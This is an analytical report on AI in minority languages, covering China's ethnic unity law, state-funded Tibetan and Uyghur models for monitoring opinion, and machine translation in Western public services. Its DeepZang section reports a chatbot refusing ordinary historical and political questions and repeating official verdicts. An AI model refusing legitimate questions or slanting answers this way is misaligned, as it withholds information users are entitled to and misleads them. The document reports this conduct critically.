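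The first draft, from September 2025, promoted Mandarin but did not make it the basic language of teaching. A legislative committee added that clause in December. According to its report, printed in the same gazette as Li's speech, some legislators and government departments had asked for consistency with the education law and the national language law, and the committee agreed that schools carry much of the responsibility for spreading Mandarin. The report does not discuss how the change would affect pupils who speak another language at home.

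Xinhua's *Unity doesn't mean uniformity* (2026), an explainer from the state news agency, presents the law as balancing a common language with the protection of minority ones. It quotes a researcher in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, who says the law codifies China's experience in fighting separatism and terrorism. It also points to policies in other countries, including France. French-only schooling contributed to the decline of Basque, so the French precedent offers speakers of minority languages little reassurance.

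Critics see the law as a break with China's older policy, which gave minorities autonomy on paper. The advocacy group International Campaign for Tibet (2026) argues that the law undermines the language rights in the constitution and the autonomy law without repealing them. Human Rights Watch (2025) warned that the draft could help the authorities erase minority language rights. Wei (2026), in *Why China’s ethnic unity law marks a shift towards assimilation*, reports criticism from the European Union and the United States. The political scientist Hoshino, in the more detached *中国における民族団結進歩促進法の制定と国家統合の再編*, finds that the law speeds up an existing move from a policy based on diversity to one based on integration.

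Some criticism of the law goes beyond its text. The International Campaign for Tibet says the law enlists children to report on their parents and compares it to the Cultural Revolution. Article 54 gives all citizens a right to report acts that undermine ethnic unity. A child could use that right against a parent, but the article does not mention children or families.

*Officials elaborate on Ethnic Unity and Progress Promotion Law, dismiss 'assimilation' allegations* (Chen and Shan, 2026) reports that officials rejected the charge of assimilation at a press conference in June. The dispute is partly about whether assimilation means banning a language, which the law does not do. NPR's *Under China's new 'unity' law, Tibetans fight to preserve language and culture* (2026) describes a 73-year-old retired nurse in Lhasa who has always spoken Tibetan and is now learning to write it at a centre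 for older people. A law can still put strong pressure on a language without banning it, by making another language the basis of schooling. The nurse's classes may keep written Tibetan in use among her generation, but they do not change the language her grandchildren are taught in.

### Models that monitor opinion

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The institute exists mainly to advise Australia's government, and the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the report. The chapter on minorities relies largely on Chinese sources, such as laboratories' websites, official announcements and a procurement notice, so its account of what the Chinese institutions want is fairly reliable regardless of who funded it.

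Chinese platforms censor posts with models built for Mandarin, which miss much of what people write in other languages. Ryan and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to fix this, because China has only about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans in a population of 1.4 billion, so the state pays for the work instead. The argument fits Korean less well, because although China has just 1.7 million ethnic Koreans, models can learn the language from the large amount of text that South Koreans write.

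| Institution | What exists | What is planned or under study |
|---|---|---|
| National Ethnic Languages Translation Bureau | Speech recognition and translation software for seven languages, from 2019–20 | |
| National Key Laboratory of Ethnic Language Intelligent Analysis and Security Governance, Minzu University of China | Language resources for more than ten languages, by its own account, and a data-sharing network of six regional universities | A platform for the "prevention and control" of public opinion |
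| National Language Resource Monitoring & Research Center, at the same university | Funding for several projects | A system that gathers and monitors minority opinion, and methods for tracking a topic across Tibetan and Chinese or Mongolian and Chinese |
| Lhasa's city government and party committee | A project to promote Tibetan language models, announced in June 2025 | Wider use of those models |

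The key laboratory, which the education ministry set up in 2023, is the clearest case. It develops language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, and one of its main aims is to use them to analyse opinion in minority communities. Its researchers collect posts, sort them by topic and extract features from text, pictures, emoticons and video. The planned platform would combine the results to detect new topics, track their spread, classify the feelings expressed about them and give officials early warning. The laboratory justifies this by saying that people with "ulterior motives" spread false information online to damage ethnic unity.

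Article 52 of the ethnic unity law requires much the same work of governments, which must identify and assess major risks in ethnic affairs and give early warning of them. The laboratory is older than the law, so the law did not create the project, but it gives officials another reason to buy such a platform.

The report's summary claims more than its case studies show, stating that China is using minority-language models to deepen surveillance and that some tools are already in testing. The two case studies of university centres document funding, research and intentions, but no police force or censor using a finished system. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partial because China publishes so little. Authorities in Xinjiang have already forced residents to install surveillance apps on their phones, so they would probably use a system that could read Uyghur posts if they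 had one.

The laboratory also wants to monitor people outside China. It describes the same technology as suitable for minority regions and for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme. Kazakhstan has about 13 million Kazakh speakers, and more than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey. In a 2022 white paper, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence complained that language barriers hindered analysis of intelligence and public opinion in neighbouring countries.

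Ryan and colleagues studied only China, so their findings do not show whether other states do the same. A national AI programme that leaves out a minority, as Bulgaria's BgGPT leaves out Romani speakers, is not enough evidence of a similar case, because this is neglect and does not involve a plan to watch or change them. A contract or research grant that tied AI in a minority language to monitoring would be much stronger evidence.

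### DeepZang and Monlam AI

Two Tibetan-language chatbots come from opposite sides of the dispute over Tibet. The company Choknor launched DeepZang in Lhasa in March 2026. Monlam AI comes from Dharamshala, the Indian town where the Tibetan exile leadership is based. Its founder, the Tibetan scholar and programmer Geshe Lobsang Monlam, built it with a small team, according to StratNews Global's *In Tibetan LLMs, It’s Dharmshala’s Monlam Vs China’s DeepZang*.

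| | DeepZang | Monlam AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Choknor, a company in Lhasa | Monlam Tibetan IT Research Centre, Dharamshala |
| First available | March 2026 | 2023 |
| Main functions | Chat, live translation, speech to text | Chat, translation, reading text in images, speech to text and text to speech |
| Stated purpose | Access to Tibetan culture, history and politics, and preventing "distorted ideologies and values" | Preserving Tibetan language and knowledge from a Tibetan perspective |
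| Access in China | Open, but users have to pay after a few questions | Blocked, according to the International Campaign for Tibet |

Choknor has collected an unusual amount of data for a minority language. *DeepZang, first AI model in Tibetan language, unveiled* (Guo and Nyima, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, reports the company's figures of nearly 70 million entries of matching text in two languages and more than 30,500 hours of speech in the three main Tibetan dialects. The text collection has about 160 times as many pairs as Bangor University published for Welsh.

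China Daily (2025) reported the launch of SunshineGLM, a large language model for Tibetan, at a university in Lhasa four months before Chinese state media called DeepZang the world's first such model. Xinhua's *Tibetan large language model DeepZang unveiled in China* (2026) makes a narrower claim, that DeepZang is the first Tibetan model to complete the national registration that China requires for generative AI. SunshineGLM's developers trained it on about 28.8 billion tokens. Even if every Tibetan letter took three tokens, the worst case, that would be 9.6 billion letters, about 35 times as much Tibetan as in the second HPLT release. The real ratio is uncertain because the data include parallel texts in Chinese and English, but Chinese institutions can evidently obtain far more Tibetan than a crawler finds on the public web.

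Outsiders will find the quality of both systems hard to judge. The Monlam centre announced in November 2025 that its chatbot had overtaken Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Tibetan, a claim that Tibetan Review's *China launches ‘World’s first Tibetan large language model’* (2026) repeats without scores. A language teacher told Guo and Nyima that DeepZang was clearly strong in Tibetan but was slow and did not explain grammar well. Other users complained about translation errors and the price.

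DeepZang could still be useful to Tibetans. The regional branch of the insurer PICC has agreed to explore using it to serve farmers and herders, some of whom struggle to deal with the company in Mandarin. Passang (2026), in *DeepZang, Monlam Think, and the Future of Tibetan AI*, a commentary concerned with digital freedom, calls the system on its face "a welcome and necessary development". Nyidon, in *China’s ‘first Tibetan AI’ claim contested as Dharamshala’s Monlam AI predates DeepZang*, reports that the human rights advocate Sophie Richardson took the opposite view and called such claims "linguistic erasure". Her phrase describes what the system leaves out better than it describes DeepZang's effect on the language, since every conversation in Tibetan is a use of Tibetan.

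### What DeepZang refuses to answer

The International Campaign for Tibet asked DeepZang questions in Tibetan and published translations of some answers. When asked whether Tibet was historically part of China, DeepZang replied that it had been since ancient times and that nobody should harm ethnic unity. It would not explain what "Tibet independence" means and told the user to ask in a legal manner. It also refused to answer questions about the national anthem, books on Tibet's political history and the Tibetans who have set themselves on fire in protest.

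One long answer from DeepZang shows good support for Tibetan alongside control over content. Asked what "Dalai Lama" means, it gave some accurate history in Tibetan, explaining how a Mongol ruler had created the title in the sixteenth century and what each part of it means. It gave the current Dalai Lama's birthplace and mentioned his Nobel Peace Prize, then repeated the Communist Party's verdict on him, calling the most important living figure in Tibetan Buddhism a hypocrite and a tool of "anti-China forces".

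The test is limited because the campaign opposes Chinese policy in Tibet, chose which answers to publish and does not say how many questions it asked. It also did not put the same questions to another model. But the answers are consistent with the developer's stated aim and with Chinese regulation. Ryan and colleagues explain that chatbots must reflect "core socialist values" and pass a government assessment before release. Under a 2025 national standard, developers must exclude any data source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or undesirable", and test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk.

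The same rules apply to Chinese chatbots in Mandarin. A Tibetan who gets no answer about the anthem from DeepZang is therefore unlikely to get one from a Chinese competitor in Mandarin, so the restriction gives her little reason to change language. A fairer test would put the same fifty questions to DeepZang in Tibetan and Mandarin, and to a leading Chinese chatbot in Mandarin. If the Tibetan answers were more restricted than the others, censorship would add to the pressure to switch to Mandarin.

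Official content can have more influence in a small language than in a large one. Suppose a government agency put 10 million characters of text online in each language, about as much as 25 long books. In the second HPLT release, that would equal:

Tibetan: 10 million / 270 million ≈ 3.7% of the text

Chinese: 10 million / 2.35 trillion ≈ 0.0004% of the text

A model that a foreign developer trained on the web could thus repeat the official view of Tibetan history in Tibetan, without the developer intending it, and give a more balanced account in English. A developer could check whether this has happened by asking its model about Tibetan history in both languages.

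Monlam AI also reflects a viewpoint. Its website shows pictures of the Dalai Lama under a heading about the blessings of its gurus, and its founder wants it to bring Tibetan religion and culture into modern technology. A secular Tibetan might find its answers one-sided. A user in India can compare the two systems, but one in Lhasa cannot if China blocks Monlam. Article 63 of China's ethnic unity law makes people outside the country liable for harming its ethnic unity. Chinese authorities could try to use it against exiles whose chatbot discusses independence, though they could do little to enforce it in India.

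### Whether monitoring makes people avoid a language

People may write less in a language if they expect the police to read it. Ryan and colleagues studied laboratories, not users, so their study does not show whether this happens with Tibetan or Uyghur. The likely effect depends on how risky it is to write in Tibetan compared with Mandarin.

Chinese censors read Mandarin best. If a new system let them read Tibetan equally well, Tibetan would lose an advantage it may have now, which is that fewer censors understand it. Tibetans would then have a reason to say less online, but not to switch to Mandarin. Some might move their conversations offline, which would reduce written Tibetan but not spoken Tibetan.

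A bad monitoring system could do more to push people into Mandarin than a good one. Let p be the share of posts that contain what the censors are looking for, t the share of those posts that the program catches, and f the share of harmless posts that it flags by mistake. Then:

share of flagged posts that are real hits = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in 1,000 Tibetan posts is of the kind the program is meant to find, and that it flags 90% of these but also 5% of harmless posts. Out of 100,000 Tibetan posts, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 4,995, so more than 98% of the flagged posts would be mistakes. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless Mandarin posts, someone sharing a recipe would be five times as likely to be flagged in Tibetan. Even with no political opinion to hide, that person would have a reason to switch to Mandarin because of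 the performance gap, out of fear rather than inconvenience.

Article 31 makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, so a company with no staff or software for reading Uyghur might also find it easier to limit all Uyghur posts than to monitor them. Better monitoring software would remove that reason for limiting a language, so it could keep the language on a platform while also exposing the people who write it.

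Using a minority language and campaigning for it also carry different risks. In 2018 a Chinese court sentenced Tashi Wangchuk, a Tibetan shopkeeper, to five years in prison for inciting separatism after he called for more Tibetan-language education in a New York Times video. He spoke openly, so the police could find him without AI. Better AI monitoring would make it easier to find people who say the same thing to a few friends in Tibetan. This monitoring might weaken the language most, because parents who want more Tibetan teaching would find it harder to organise.

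### What AI adds to the pressure

Minority children in China would face pressure to use Mandarin even if language models did not exist. The Inner Mongolia People's Congress's *内蒙古自治区实施《中华人民共和国国家通用语言文字法》办法* (2021), the region's rules on Mandarin, took effect in January 2022, eleven months before ChatGPT appeared. One of their stated purposes is to maintain Mandarin's dominant position, although they also include a promise to protect minority languages. According to the Associated Press (2026), pupils there can now study Mongolian only as a foreign language, for one hour a day. The change set off mass protests and a crackdown. The International Campaign for Tibet traces local ethnic unity rules in Tibetan areas to 2010.

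AI contributes most directly by making it cheaper to watch people. An office that wants to read Tibetan posts has had to find staff who know the language, and each person can read only a limited number. A model could read all the posts and flag the few that look suspicious, but staff would still have to judge those. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors in China and found that companies still needed people for cultural and political judgement. A minority-language system would probably need people even more, because its models are weaker.

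AI also makes it easier for a government to support a language without teaching in it. The revised national language law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家通用语言文字法* (2025), promotes the use of Mandarin in computing and in "intelligent" systems. The ethnic unity law provides for minority language support in computing but does not mention intelligent systems. The state has still backed Tibetan and Uyghur models. Officials can cite these as proof that the languages are thriving, while pupils learn mathematics and history in Mandarin. A child could use a chatbot, dictation and subtitles in Tibetan and still grow up more confident in Mandarin.

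Comparing ethnic Koreans and Tibetans in China may show how much the quality of AI matters when schools stop teaching in a minority language. Pupils from both groups are subject to the same rule on teaching in Mandarin, but language models are much better in Korean than in Tibetan because of South Korea. If young ethnic Koreans in China give up their language about as fast as young Tibetans do, good AI probably does very little to protect a language once schools have stopped teaching in it. The comparison would have to allow for migration, since many ethnic Koreans have moved to Chinese cities or to South Korea.

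## What happens when public services use AI in minority languages

China's ethnic unity law deliberately makes Mandarin the working language of government. Elsewhere, a public office can unintentionally push people towards the dominant language, for example if clerks answer callers who speak Spanish but a machine answers those who speak Basque. Language commissioners warned against this in September 2026. Wales has detailed rules against it, while the United States government is cutting multilingual services and recommends machine translation for some of those that remain. No study appears to have measured whether people change language after an office starts using AI.

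### How an office can add pressure without meaning to

Suppose a tax office in Bilbao has many Spanish-speaking clerks but few who speak Basque, so it gives the Basque line to a voice assistant. The assistant handles simple questions well. But a woman who wants to dispute a bill needs someone who can look at her file and use judgement. She also speaks Spanish, so she rings the Spanish line, and the next time she needs help she rings it first. The office then sees fewer Basque calls, concludes that there is little demand and has even less reason to hire Basque-speaking clerks.

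A public office can push people toward the dominant language by buying a system that works only in that language. From January 2023 to January 2025, asylum seekers at the Mexican border had to book most appointments with US officials through an app, CBP One. It was available in English, Spanish and Haitian Creole, so Maya speakers from Guatemala had to manage in Spanish or find someone to help. Nobody designed the app to make people give up Maya languages such as Mam or Q'eqchi', but it still put those languages at a disadvantage, and this did not depend on a language model.

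The Welsh Language Commissioner's *Artificial Intelligence and the Welsh language* (2025) summarises seminars held in 2024, where Welsh organisations described a similar problem. They sometimes could not use AI because it did not support Welsh, and using it only in English risked breaking their language duties. They were most worried about education, where a better AI tool in English could make Welsh-medium teaching look second-rate. They also lacked data on how people use Welsh-language services, which makes it hard to design good ones.

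The commissioner finds that many models already handle Welsh well but that providers do not always enable it. Some chatbots on WhatsApp answer in Welsh and then say they do not support the language, as Meta's assistant did in Catalan. A council that tests such a chatbot only in English would not discover this problem.

### The commissioners' warning

Tuairisc.ie's *Fainic curtha ag coimisinéirí teanga faoi úsáid na hintleachta saorga* (11 September 2026), an Irish-language news article, reported that Canadian language commissioners had criticised the idea of using AI to provide services in minority languages. Carl Bouchard, Ontario's French language services commissioner, said that speakers of the majority and minority languages should get the same kind of service. By that standard, an office should not use AI to serve French speakers if its staff serve English speakers.

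Law Times' *Ontario ombudsman warns French Language Services Act exemptions threaten French service rights* describes Bouchard's annual report for 2024–25, which covers 315 complaints and inquiries. In it, he warns that broad use of exemptions is eroding the right to French services that the law guarantees. If an office could count a chatbot as its French service, it would have another way to avoid the law's requirements.

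His rule is also easy to enforce. An inspector only has to find out who answers the phone in each language, and does not need to test a model or speak French. But the rule compares the kind of service, not its quality. If the office also replaced its English-speaking clerks with AI, it would satisfy the rule even if the AI made three times as many mistakes in French as in English.

The main argument against the rule is that many offices have no bilingual staff. If a village office in northern Ontario has no French-speaking clerk, forbidding a French chatbot does not give it one, and people who speak only French are left without a service they can use. Bilingual people lose little service because they can still get help from a clerk in English, the language they would have to use with the clerk even if the chatbot were allowed.

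A narrower rule would allow AI where there was previously no service in the minority language, but forbid offices from replacing staff with it. Suppose a council has a Basque-speaking clerk two days a week and Spanish-speaking clerks on all five. Bouchard's rule would leave Basque speakers with no service in their language on the other three days. The narrower rule would let the council use a chatbot on those days, provided it kept the clerk.

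Even then, the chatbot might remove the pressure to hire a Basque-speaking clerk for the other three days of the working week. Legislators could prevent this by not counting AI towards a duty to provide service in the minority language. The council would still be in breach on those days, but Basque speakers would have some help while it recruited.

### The United States

The United States has gone in the opposite direction. In August 2000, President Clinton signed Executive Order 13166, which required federal agencies to work out how to give people with limited English meaningful access to their services. Organisations that received federal money also had to provide such access. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14224 "Designating English as the Official Language of the United States"* lists the four factors these organisations were to weigh under the Justice Department's 2002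 guidance: how many people with limited English they dealt with, how often they did so, how important the service was, and what resources they had.

On 1 March 2025, President Trump revoked the 2000 order and made English the official language. His order did not require agencies to stop offering services in other languages, but within two weeks the news site Government Executive reported that the administration had cancelled a contract for interpreters on a Homeland Security phone line, and that staff would be told to end calls if they were not fluent in the caller's language. In April, the Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance.

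The department's main instructions came in a memo of 14 July 2025, the Office of the Attorney General's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025). It announces an effort to minimise "non-essential" multilingual services and encourages agencies to consider which programmes would work better in English alone. It also encourages them to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to communicate with people who have limited English, because this could save money. Agencies should also consider spending the savings on English teaching and assimilation, so the pressure to assimilate is partly deliberate.

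The memo gives no method for checking machine translations. It says that information in other languages should be accurate if an agency considers the service critical to its mission, and should carry a note that the English version is authoritative. A reader who relied on a faulty translation would have little recourse. The government's own advice on translation technology, quoted in beSpacific's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all*, is stricter and says that "all translations should be checked by a competent human translator".

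A less noticed part of the memo matters more for unintended pressure. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Under regulations based on it, a practice could count as discrimination because of its effects, even if nobody meant to discriminate. In the memo, the department says it will no longer rely on this "disparate impact" test and directs other agencies to do the same, arguing that the Supreme Court has since read Title VI as covering only intentional discrimination. On that reading, a clinic that gives Spanish speakers an unreliable translation program to save money does not violate Title VI unless it is using language as a cover for discriminating by national origin.

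The Justice Department also suspended its language-access website (Department of Justice, *Limited English Proficiency*, 2025). In August 2025 the Education Department withdrew its 2015 guidance on pupils learning English. Homeland Security withdrew its own language guidance in July 2026, according to Quintero Bonilla's *Crece la incertidumbre para millones de inmigrantes* (2026). By October, the health department had a final rule ending the disparate impact test (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

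The Justice Department had promised new guidance within 180 days, by January 2026, but issued it ten months late, on 12 November. The guidance tells agencies that they "should strive to operate solely in English" (Political Wire, *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only*, 2026). The public can comment until 11 January (Williams, *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language*, 2026).

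Title VI still applies. The National Health Law Program, a legal advocacy group, stresses in *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* that the order and the 2025 memo bind only federal agencies and do not change the duties of the bodies those agencies fund, such as state and local health departments. But those bodies have lost much of the guidance that explained what their duties meant in practice.

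Chu, Meng and Vargas (2025), members of Congress who oppose the memo, say that more than 25.7 million people, over 8% of the population, have limited English. For most of them, the immediate problem is access to services. Any effect on language shift is more likely to come through families. If a hospital no longer offers a Spanish interpreter, a bilingual daughter may have to interpret for her mother and so learn that important business happens in English. But children of immigrants in the United States were already shifting to English while the 2000 order was in force, so language services alone did not prevent the shift.

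### Errors in clinics, courts and disaster offices

The accuracy of machine translation can vary widely between languages. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2021), Taira, Kreger and colleagues had volunteers judge 400 translations. Google Translate kept the overall meaning in 94% of the Spanish translations, but in only 67.5% of the Farsi and 55% of the Armenian. In one Armenian instruction about pain relief, it translated "ibuprofen" as "anti-tank missile".

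A patient usually gets several such sentences at once. If errors were independent of each other, the chance that all of five sentences kept their meaning would be:

Spanish: 0.94⁵ ≈ 73%

Armenian: 0.55⁵ ≈ 5%

Translation programs have improved a lot since then, so today's best systems probably keep the meaning more often than these figures suggest. The study is better evidence that a hospital can't infer a program's quality in Armenian from its quality in Spanish. The missile mistranslation was fairly safe because no patient would believe it, but a wrong dose would be harder to notice.

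Small errors can be just as damaging in asylum cases, where officials look for contradictions. *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (Deck, 2023), an article in Rest of World, describes a Pashto-speaking woman whose claim a US court rejected. She had said in interviews that she went through one event alone, but her written statement suggested others were with her. A translator who later checked the papers found that a translation program had changed "I" to "we". The English was fluent, so the judge saw a change in her story rather than a mistranslation.

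The best documented failure in an Indigenous language did not, as far as is known, involve AI. After a typhoon hit western Alaska in September 2022, the US disaster agency FEMA paid a Californian company to translate information on financial help into Yup'ik and Iñupiaq. KYUK, a local public radio station, found that the Yup'ik text was nonsense. One sentence said that someone would go hunting very early and bring nothing. A linguist traced the phrases to field notes taken in Yupik villages in eastern Russia in the 1940s, which someone had apparently cut up and rearranged. The company refunded $116,000.

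FEMA's staff could not read the Yup'ik translations they had bought, and an office that uses a chatbot in a language none of its staff speak cannot read the chatbot's answers either. The translations looked like Yup'ik, just as the articles on the Greenlandic Wikipedia looked like Greenlandic. Most Yup'ik speakers also read English, so many could turn to the English version. This prevented some harm, but they also learned that the government's Yup'ik was not worth reading.

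Most models are better at reading a small language than at writing it, so an office can start accepting letters in Scottish Gaelic before it can safely send Gaelic replies that no one has checked.

### What the law requires

The European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages, a Council of Europe treaty from 1992, follows a similar order. States choose which of its commitments to accept. For dealings with public authorities, the weaker options let people submit documents or applications in the minority language. A stronger option also gives them a reply in that language, and another requires officials who deal with the public to use it. States can meet their commitments by providing translation, or by recruiting and training officials who know the language. The treaty excludes the languages of migrants, and France has never ratified it.

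Machine translation could help a state accept applications and reply to them. A chatbot probably could not satisfy a commitment about officials, since it is not an official. The treaty's Committee of Experts, which monitors how states apply the treaty, does not settle this question in its general statement on AI, published by the Council of Europe. The Committee welcomes AI applications in minority languages and says they can make everyday use of the languages easier and help states meet their commitments. It also notes that these applications require the collection of language data, but it sets no standard for how good a public chatbot has to be.

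Wales has gone further. More than 130 organisations have to follow Welsh language standards, under which they must treat Welsh no less favourably than English. The commissioner's 2025 policy applies these standards to AI and lists uses that are likely to break them:

- translating official documents by AI without human review
- running a chatbot or voice system that works only in English
- training staff with an AI system that has no Welsh content
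- shortlisting job applicants with a system whose training data put Welsh speakers at a disadvantage

The last item could affect services for years, because an office that hires fewer Welsh speakers will later have fewer to answer the phone. The policy also warns against designing a service in English and adding Welsh at the end, since the result may be correct but hard to use.

The commissioner does not define correct and natural Welsh, and suggests that organisations rely on fluent reviewers, existing language guidelines and user feedback. This leaves organisations room for judgement, including room to decide that their own chatbots are good enough. In evidence from the year before, the Welsh Language Commissioner (2024) had accepted that organisations need the chance to experiment with AI. In the policy, the commissioner now promises periodic audits, and acknowledges that there were few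 cases of AI providing services in Welsh and little evidence of misuse. The rules are therefore largely untested. The maximum penalty for breaking a standard is £5,000, less than many organisations would save by skipping human review.

Irish law concentrates on staff. A 2021 amendment to the Official Languages Act aims for at least 20% of new recruits to public bodies to be competent in Irish by the end of 2030. Meeting that target would make Bouchard's rule much easier to follow, but The Irish Times' *Irish language commissioner highlights ‘concerning pattern’ of missed deadlines* (2026) reports that the government has not yet implemented key provisions of the amendment. In Northern Ireland, *Progress being made on language standards in North despite opposition* (Ó Liatháin, 2026) reports that the Irish language commissioner, Pól Deeds, expected to draft standards for public bodies over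 the summer of 2026 and then consult the public. He could include AI from the start, whereas Wales had to fit it into standards from 2016.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 hardly addresses these issues. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including some that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits or to examine asylum applications. Translation as such is not listed as high-risk. The Act's preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work that may fall outside the high-risk rules, although an error in such a document caused the Afghan woman's claim in the United States to fail.

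The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that suit the setting where the systems will operate, and to state how accurate they are. A regulator could take this to mean that a system for deciding benefits in Bilbao needs testing in Basque, but the Act does not require equal performance across languages. Its explicit language requirements are mostly about paperwork that authorities must be able to read. It also requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines, but this would not tell a Basque speaker using a chatbot that Spanish speakers are served by a human clerk.

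### Tests, contracts and the right to a person

The most basic remedy is to test a system in each language before buying it. Fluent speakers would check its answers to real letters and questions, and count the serious errors, meaning those that could cost someone money, health or a legal right. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of finding none in n texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, an office needs

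0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 300 texts without a serious error

At ten minutes a text, the review takes 50 hours and costs £2,000 at £40 an hour. If each of the 130 Welsh organisations tested the same chatbot separately, they would spend £260,000 in total, so sharing one test would make more sense. They would have to repeat it when the supplier changed the model, because newer models sometimes do worse in a small language. The Welsh policy encourages testing in Welsh before use but does not specify how many texts to check.

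A contract can also require equal quality in both languages and let the office withhold payment if the supplier falls short. This gives a company a reason to improve its Basque even if that wins it no extra customers. But small differences in quality are expensive to prove. Suppose a system makes serious errors in 1% of Spanish letters and 2% of Basque ones. By the formula used above for the language choice experiment, an office would have to check about 2,300 letters in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the checking rates used above, that would cost about £15,000 per language. A maximum error rate for each language is cheaper to enforce, and a supplier can't meet it by making the Spanish worse.

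Strict clauses can also rule out every system an office could buy. In recent tests, even Microsoft's commercial speech recognition got more than a fifth of the words wrong in Irish, so no Irish phone system built on it would match an English one. A council bound by an equal-quality clause would have to keep human staff on both its Irish and English phone lines. Bouchard wants this, but English speakers would then wait longer for an AI assistant that might have served them well, and some would blame Irish for the delay.

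Human review is the remedy with the clearest legal backing. Besides the Welsh policy, a 2024 US health department rule under the Affordable Care Act requires a qualified translator to check machine translations when the text is critical to a patient's rights or care, or when accuracy is essential. Review takes up some of the time AI saves, but not all of it. Wales's free translation service for businesses and charities translated about 615,000 words in 2024–25. A translator who could translate 2,500 words a day or check 5,000 would need 246 working days to translate that much without AI, and 123 to check AI translations of it.

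Review works for leaflets and letters but not for live conversations, where nobody can check each answer before the user gets it. A right to switch to a person who speaks the language would protect people better in those conversations, and it need not be expensive. If a voice assistant answers 2,000 calls a year in Basque for an office, and 30% of callers ask for a person and talk for 15 minutes, those conversations take 150 hours. That is less than a tenth of a full-time job, so ten offices could share one clerk, who could also report the assistant's mistakes. The assistant should offer the transfer itself, because most young Welsh speakers in the commissioner's survey would not ask for a service in Welsh unless it was obvious that they could have one.

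Publishing error rates by language would let speakers, journalists and other offices see which systems are good enough. None of the European rules described above requires it. In the United States, a draft bill from CAPAC (2026), the Asian Pacific American caucus in Congress, would come close by making federal agencies set measurable indicators for the accuracy and quality of their language services, collect data on use and complaints, and correct the failures they find. Complaints alone would be a poor measure, because people often cannot tell that a translation is wrong, and a bilingual person who can tell may switch to the dominant language instead of complaining. An agency would have to pay fluent speakers to check a random sample, including conversations that began in the minority language and ended in the dominant one.
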